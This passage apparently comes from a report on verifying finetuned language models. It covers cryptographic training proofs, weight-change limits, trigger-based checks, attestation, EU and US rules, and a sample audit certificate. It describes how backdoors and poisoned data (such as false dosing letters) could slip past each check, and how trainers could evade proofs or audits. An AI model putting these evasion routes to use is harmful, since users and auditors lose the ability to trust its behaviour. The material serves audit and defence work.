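where f_θ(S) is the model's output on those texts and L is a measure they agreed on beforehand, such as the average loss. The order matters because a trainer who knew the texts in advance could have trained the model on them.

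The hospital could use this to prove that its model predicts new medical letters better than the base model does. But finetuning on another hospital's letters would probably have a similar effect, so the result is weak evidence of which letters the hospital used.

The method could also help with membership tests on hosted models. Liang and colleagues suggest using it to prove a model's loss on one disputed text. The proof would make the loss trustworthy, but the membership test based on it would be wrong just as often. The method is better used with canaries, which are strings planted in the training data, because investigators can calculate the test's false positive rate. Comparing a planted string with 999 random ones would take about 14 hours at 50 seconds per string.

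The time needed for a proof doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs and include only the operations the prototype covers, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. Committing to the weights took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the trainer only has to do this once.

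If the hospital hosts the model instead of handing over the weights, buyers also need proof that the committed model produced the replies they receive. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier system that took nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. A company called Attestable now reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on one GPU.

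### Limiting how far the weights moved

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, prove that the weight difference Δ stays within an agreed limit. They offer three kinds of limit:

- *Rank.* A matrix of rank r is a sum of r simple pieces, each a column times a row. The trainer commits to the pieces, and the verifier checks at a random point that they add up to Δ.
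- *Sparsity.* The trainer commits to a list of at most k changed weights, Δ′. The verifier draws a random vector s and checks that s · Δ = s · Δ′. If the trainer has left out even one change, the two sides agree with a probability of only 1/q, where q is the number of values each entry of s can take.
- *Norm.* The verifier adds up the entries of Δ with random plus and minus signs, many times over. Large totals suggest that the change is larger than the trainer declared.

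For a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof took 8.2 minutes to generate and 310 milliseconds to check. The proof is useful mainly when the weights are secret, since anyone with both sets of weights can measure the difference directly. An honest trainer who merges an adapter into the base weights may fail the rank test, because rounding the merged weights adds small errors that don't have low rank.

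The norm test seems weaker than Shang and Chen report. They say that it almost always rejects a change more than 10% over the limit ε. But their formula accepts random totals of up to

ε √(2 log(2m/δ))

where m is the number of totals and δ is the allowed error rate. With their limit of 0.05 and the error rate they quote, m is about 8,300 (taking an unspecified constant as 1) and the threshold is 7.8ε. By their own inequality, a rank-one change 10% over the limit would fail such a test less than once in a million times. Their program may use a stricter threshold than the one in the paper.

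### Checking an outside finetuning service

A hospital without its own GPUs might send its letters to a finetuning service and then want to know whether the service used them. With *vTune*, the customer adds some examples that teach the model a secret response to a trigger. After training, the customer sends the model the trigger and checks for the response.

The test takes as few as 1,600 extra tokens and at most ten queries, and typically costs $1 to $3. The p-values were around 10⁻⁴⁵, so a model that had not trained on the marked examples would essentially never pass by chance. The service doesn't have to generate a proof. But the test can't show that the service used every letter, or that it added nothing of its own.

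The table gives an example of a bad finetune that could pass each of the four checks.

| Design | What a valid result establishes | A bad finetune that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Akgül and colleagues | Every update followed the declared program on committed data | The committed data includes poisoned examples |
| Liang and colleagues | The committed model gets the stated score on the auditor's texts | A secret trigger that isn't in those texts causes harmful behaviour |
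| Shang and Chen | The weight difference is within the agreed limit | The harmful behaviour needs only a small change |
| *vTune* | The model trained on the customer's marked examples | The service also trained it on other data |

Even a very strict limit in the third row can allow a hidden behaviour, because a rank-one change is enough to make a model respond to a secret trigger. Shang and Chen cite research suggesting that backdoors usually need larger or higher-rank changes, but they acknowledge that their proof doesn't certify the model's behaviour.

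### Repeating the training or trusting the hardware

Proof of learning is an older approach that requires less computation. A verifier repeats some of the training steps recorded in the trainer's log. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), researchers first formalised the idea in 2021 but later found ways to produce false proofs with little computation. As of 2024, nobody had solved this problem or made the method practical for the largest models.

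*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) explains that attackers exploit the small differences a verifier has to allow, and proposes a scheme meant to make cheating pointless instead of impossible. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor looks for backdoors by repeating individual training steps, and needs to compare only the model's last layer or layers.

Spot checks work poorly against rare tampering. If the trainer tampered with k steps and the verifier repeats a random share q of all the steps, the chance that the verifier misses every tampered step is about (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 10%, a trainer who tampered with 50 steps would escape detection about 0.5% of the time, but one who tampered with a single step would escape 90% of the time. The verifier also needs the data for every step it repeats, so the hospital would have to show it some of the letters.

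Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to prevent even the computer's owner from altering what runs there. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, and buyers check the signature. The hospital could use this to show that an approved program trained the model on the committed letters. Xia and colleagues describe the approach as fast, but buyers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the environment.

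Akgül and colleagues offer attestation as an addition to their proof, and found that it made training only 3% to 6% slower. However, they kept the activations and gradients outside the protected environment, so this figure doesn't show how much protecting the whole training run would slow it down. Memory is another constraint. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers to check that a provider used the agreed data, model and settings. It assumes that each individual array of weights fits in protected memory, but not that the whole model does.

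### The cost for larger models

Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. A finetune that takes one GPU-hour would need about 1,000 GPU-hours of proving, or six weeks on one GPU. Memory also limits what a trainer can prove. When Xia and colleagues repeated the test by Liao and colleagues on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, the step needed 45 gigabytes, more than a 40-gigabyte GPU can hold.

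Kimi K3 is far bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Shang and Chen consider even 70 to 500 billion parameters an engineering challenge for their method, which doesn't prove any training steps. Full finetuning takes more computation than LoRA because every weight changes. Liang and colleagues cite a system that took 882 seconds to prove one full training step for an image network with only 10 million parameters.

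In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training text during the run, so the trainer can't commit to that text in advance. The proof would therefore also have to cover how the model wrote the text and how the training program scored it.

### Training outside the record

The hospital's proof covers only the steps between the base model and the finished one. If the base is a public model, buyers can compare its hash with the published one. But if the hospital supplies its own base model, it could first train that model on forbidden letters and then give a valid proof of a proper finetune. It could also continue training after the proof, so buyers need to check that the hash of the model they receive matches the finished model's hash in the proof.

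Forbidden data can also influence the model without appearing in any training step. The hospital could have a language model rewrite the forbidden letters, then commit to the new versions. It could also run 100 finetunes on permitted letters and release the one that does best on the forbidden ones. The proof would be valid in both cases, because every update would use only committed records.

Proving that a particular text is *not* in the committed set has a similar weakness. The hospital could sort the records' hashes and show that the text's hash is missing from where it would belong. But changing one comma in a text gives it a completely different hash, so the proof rules out only an exact copy.

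### What the committed data teaches

A proof that the hospital trained a model on a certain set of letters doesn't show what the model learned from them. Suppose someone at the hospital added 200 false letters recommending an unsafe dose of a drug before the hospital committed to the set. The hospital could truthfully prove that it trained only on that set, and the model could still give dangerous advice. Even reading the letters might not be enough, since a model can pick up a trait from data in which neither people nor language models can detect it.

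The hospital could combine a proof of the training with a proof of the finished model's scores, if both refer to the same weights. Buyers could then choose questions about drug doses and be sure that the model they tested had trained only on committed records. They would probably find the false advice if they asked about the right drug, but they couldn't test every prompt.

Somebody also has to confirm that the records are what the hospital says they are. In the system by Akgül and colleagues, each record's hash covers labels for its source, licence and policy category. The proof does not check that these labels are correct, so a mislabelled letter could pass a check on permissions or quotas. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses this with signed information about authorised datasets, and links the model to those datasets without proving every training step.

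An ethics board could sign the hospital's commitment after checking a sample of the letters. If it examined 300 letters at random and found permission for all of them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the full set lacked permission, though that could still be up to 100 letters. The buyers would never see a letter, but they would have to trust that the board checked the sample properly.

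## What regulators ask for and what evidence could meet it

The hospital proved facts about its training voluntarily. No regulator has to accept such a proof. As of December 2026, none of the rules in the table below requires one or sets a maximum error rate for tests of what a model learned.

| Rule | Does it reach finetunes? | Can officials demand the data? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Yes for the original provider's own, but only enormous ones by anyone else | They can demand documentation, but don't check for individual works |
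| EU data protection law | Yes, of any size, if personal data is involved | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission deletion orders | Yes, if the company used the data in question | Yes, from a company under investigation |
| Illinois audit law | Only for the largest models and richest developers | No, but a private auditor can see what it reasonably needs |
| White House accord | Only the signatories' own frontier models | No |

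### The EU's summary of training content

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training, including finetuning.

On the form, providers name the largest public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, but they don't have to list individual works. For licensed data, they state only that they have some and what type it is, such as text or images. They give the amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A novelist might learn that a provider scraped a certain website, but not whether the provider used their novel.

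On the form, providers that generated training data with another AI model must name that model if it is a general-purpose model on the market. This would help an auditor who is worried about subliminal learning, because the method that recovered a teacher's preference for cats from lists of numbers requires this information. However, the form has no entry for the system prompt, which gave the teacher that preference.

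Most finetuners never have to fill in the form. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a finetuner would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion, because computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Three passes through 10,000 patient letters of 500 tokens each come to 15 million tokens, a millionth of the original training.

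A finetuner above the threshold has to name the base model and describe only the data used for the modification. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand technical documentation that describes the training data, and it can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission notes that the office will not check whether a provider used specific content. The Act also lets officials see the training data of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, but those rules don't apply yet.

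### When a model counts as anonymous

EU data protection law has no size threshold. If a finetune contains personal data, the company that uses it needs a legal basis, and people may have a right to erasure. A developer can avoid these duties by showing that the model is anonymous.

In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set out how they should judge such a claim. The chance of extracting a person's data from the model, or of getting it through queries, must be insignificant. The authority has to consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", but the condition applies to every person in the training data. A low average risk across 10,000 patients would not be enough if one patient's letters were easy to extract.

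Some finetunes can't pass, such as the EDPB's example of a model finetuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice. For other models, the EDPB's opinion says authorities should expect a record of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. It adds that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The same limit applies to relearning tests.

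National authorities can demand access to the personal data. If they find that a developer used it unlawfully, they can order the developer to erase part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model. They must consider whether the order is proportionate, and may take into account that the developer could retrain instead. Retraining a small finetune from the base model takes little compute, so a developer would find it hard to argue that retraining is too burdensome.

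Companies that deploy someone else's model have duties too. If the model contains personal data, they should make an appropriate check that its developer did not use that data unlawfully. This includes considering where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. A company that picks a Hugging Face finetune that comes with only one line about its training data would have little to base that check on.

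### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to destroy face recognition models developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models developed with children's data, and a 2023 settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to destroy models developed with customers' images.

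Such orders can apply to a model that used the data for only part of its training, which would include a finetune. The company could then revert to the base model if the base had not trained on the same data. If the finetune is a separate LoRA adapter, the company only has to delete the adapter. It is less clear what should happen to another model that trained on the finetuned model's output and may have picked up some of what the finetuned model learned.

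Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The statement covers what the company did, which fits the finding by Thudi and colleagues that auditors can check only a provider's procedure, not the final weights. FTC staff can demand records to check such a statement, but those records might not show a copy of the model on an employee's laptop.

### Audits in Illinois and under the White House accord

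*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed the law in July 2026. The revenue threshold for the audit is $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

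The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's full text in May, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any finetuning by the developer. The original developer is not responsible for versions that unrelated companies make. Those companies are responsible for their own versions only if they meet the definition of a frontier developer themselves. The bill's final wording may differ in places.

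The auditor checks whether the developer follows the law's rules on managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. It gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this. If a developer's safety plan relied on filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, the auditor could reasonably ask to see the filter and some of the data. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must describe the methods and the information reviewed, but it doesn't have to give the methods' error rates.

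The text also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that announces it has removed dangerous knowledge would be much better able to defend that claim if it had first run a serious relearning test.

The White House accord covers some of the same companies but has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight for frontier models: controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

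### How sure a court has to be

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than false, which means a probability above 50%. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach a number to that standard, so the 95% used here is only for illustration.

US federal judges also decide whether a technical method is reliable enough to present in court. In *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed several factors to consider, including whether anyone has tested the method and its known or potential error rate. Some state courts, including those in Illinois, ask instead whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

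A test's error rates determine how far a positive result can move the probability. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and

odds after the test = odds before the test × TPR / FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If other evidence suggests a 10% chance that a trainer used a certain text, the odds are 1 to 9. To get above 50%, the ratio TPR/FPR has to be more than 9. To reach 95%, it has to be at least 171.

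| Evidence | TPR / FPR | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, document inserted once | 3.8 | 30% |
| Llama 2 adapter, news articles | 17.6 | 66% |
| Llama 2, full finetuning, news articles | 99 | 92% |
| Planted canary ranked first of 1,000, if this happens for 20% of trainers who used the page | at least 200 | at least 96% |

The second and third results would be enough for a civil case, but not for the 95% standard. No test with a 1% false positive rate could meet that standard here, because even if it detected every trainer, the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate would be only 100.

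The tests in the first three rows also depend on the false positive rate measured in an experiment holding for the disputed work. Zhang and colleagues argue that an outsider usually can't establish this, and a judge who considers the known error rate might exclude the test for that reason. A canary avoids this problem.

The burden of proof can matter as much as the test. For some LoRA adapters, a negative result from a membership test is very weak evidence that the data wasn't used. An author who has to prove that the trainer used a book would lose for lack of evidence, and a clinic that has to show its model is anonymous couldn't rely on the negative result. According to the EDPB, an authority that can't confirm that the clinic took effective measures to anonymize the model may find the clinic in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

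### Matching evidence to the claim

A regulator could accept different evidence for each kind of claim, provided that the auditor discloses the figures needed to judge it.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What the auditor should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The finetune taught the model X | The finetuned model shows X and the base model doesn't | How often each model showed it, and on which prompts |
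| The trainer used this text | A canary, or a membership test with comparable unused texts | The false positive rate, how the auditor measured it and how many texts the auditor tested |
| The finetune has no hidden behaviour of a certain kind | A search that the auditor also ran on blind test models and clean controls | The shares of hidden behaviours caught and of clean models wrongly flagged |
| The developer removed this knowledge | Attempts to bring it back by retraining | The attack budget: methods, tokens, which weights the testers retrained and the best score |
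| The trainer used only the declared data | A commitment made before training, with a proof or a rerun | When the trainer made the commitment, and which steps the auditor checked |

Evidence about hidden behaviours is the least ready, because most published tests include no clean models. In a blind test, an outside organisation would make models with hidden behaviours and mix them with clean finetunes, without telling the auditor which were which.

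The number of models needed depends on how low an error rate the auditor wants to show. If the auditor makes no mistakes on n models, the true error rate is below e with 95% confidence when

(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 10% of hidden behaviours, an auditor would have to test it on 29 models with hidden behaviours and catch every one. To show a false positive rate below 5%, the auditor would have to test 59 clean models without a false alarm, or 299 for a rate below 1%. Making that many test models is feasible with small adapters, since Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of them for one experiment. It would be much more expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

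The test models should also differ from those used to develop the method, since the adapters Goel and colleagues trained did not generalize to other kinds of finetune.

Commitments take the least effort of any item in the table. A regulator could require finetuners to file a hash of their dataset before training, and computing one for 10,000 letters takes seconds. The hash alone would not prove that the finetuner trained on those letters. But if a dispute arose two years later, the regulator could use it to detect any changes to the dataset the finetuner handed over.

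### Forcing a trainer to show the data

An order to hand over the training data is the most direct remedy. An investigator could search 10,000 documents for an author's name in seconds, without needing to know a membership test's false positive rate. The documents also help investigators check claims about the model's behaviour, since they often suggest what to ask it.

Trainers may object to disclosing their dataset because it can be the most valuable part of a finetune when carefully selected, and a rival could copy it. The European Commission left the exact data mix out of the public training-data summary partly to protect trade secrets. The dataset may also contain other people's private information. For example, an author who suspects a clinic of training on a medical textbook has no right to read the patients' letters in the same dataset.

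Courts and regulators can often answer both objections by appointing a neutral expert to search the data on the trainer's premises and report only whether it contains the work. The Illinois text has similar on-site rules for auditors.

Incomplete records are a harder problem. For models released before August 2025, the European Commission lets providers leave gaps in the summary if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve. A finetuner usually doesn't have the base model's data, so it can't hand that over. A dishonest trainer could also remove the disputed book from the files before the expert inspects them.

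For a small finetune, the expert can check for this by repeating the training on the files provided, if the trainer also supplies the code, settings and random seed. If the resulting model differs from the original finetune by more than rounding error could explain, that would suggest that something is missing or that the records are wrong. The same check on a large pretrained model would cost far too much.

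A regulator with the complete training data still can't be sure what the model learned. A model finetuned on lists of numbers can pick up a trait that nobody sees in them, and a search for a book's text would miss a version rewritten by a language model. Compelled access to the data therefore works best for claims about which texts a trainer used, especially in a small finetune. For claims about the model's behaviour, such access should supplement tests of the model.

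### An example of an audit certificate

Suppose the company looking for a customer-service assistant asks an independent auditor to check a finetune for hidden behaviours. The certificate below is an illustration, and all its results are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | The finetuned weights, identified by their hash, and the named base model |
| Claim | The auditor's test found none of 12 listed behaviours, such as steering customers towards one supplier |
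| Access | Base and finetuned weights, but no training data or logs |
| Test | A procedure fixed in advance, run once on this model and on 120 blind test models made by another organisation |
| Missed behaviours | The test caught 54 of 60 models with a listed behaviour, so its true detection rate is at least 81% (with 95% confidence) |
| False alarms | It flagged 2 of 60 clean models, so its true false positive rate is at most 10% (with 95% confidence) |
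| Not covered | Behaviours not on the list, behaviours with a secret trigger, and whether the trainer used any particular text |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the weights or publishes a way to defeat the test |

The certificate covers only what the test found, because the auditor can't establish that the listed behaviours are absent. The buyer can still use a clean result to estimate the chance that the model has one of them. If 5% of similar finetunes do, a clean result lowers the chance for this model to about 0.5%. With the least favourable rates in the certificate, 81% for detection and 10% for false positives, the chance is 1.1%.

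These figures are averages over the 12 behaviours. With 60 test models, each behaviour appears in five, so catching all five would show only that the detection rate for that behaviour is above 55%. A buyer who is mainly worried about one behaviour should ask for more test models with that behaviour.

The certificate expires when the weights change because even compression can bring back something that training had suppressed. The buyer could tell from a changed hash that the certificate no longer applies. The certificate also has a time limit because trainers can learn to defeat a published test, for example by diluting the training data with general web text.

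A detection rate of 90% is also optimistic. The auditor succeeded only 59% of the time with the best tool that Shenoy and colleagues tested on AuditBench, even with ten guesses per audit. At that rate, with the same number of false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden behaviour from 5% to only about 2.2%.
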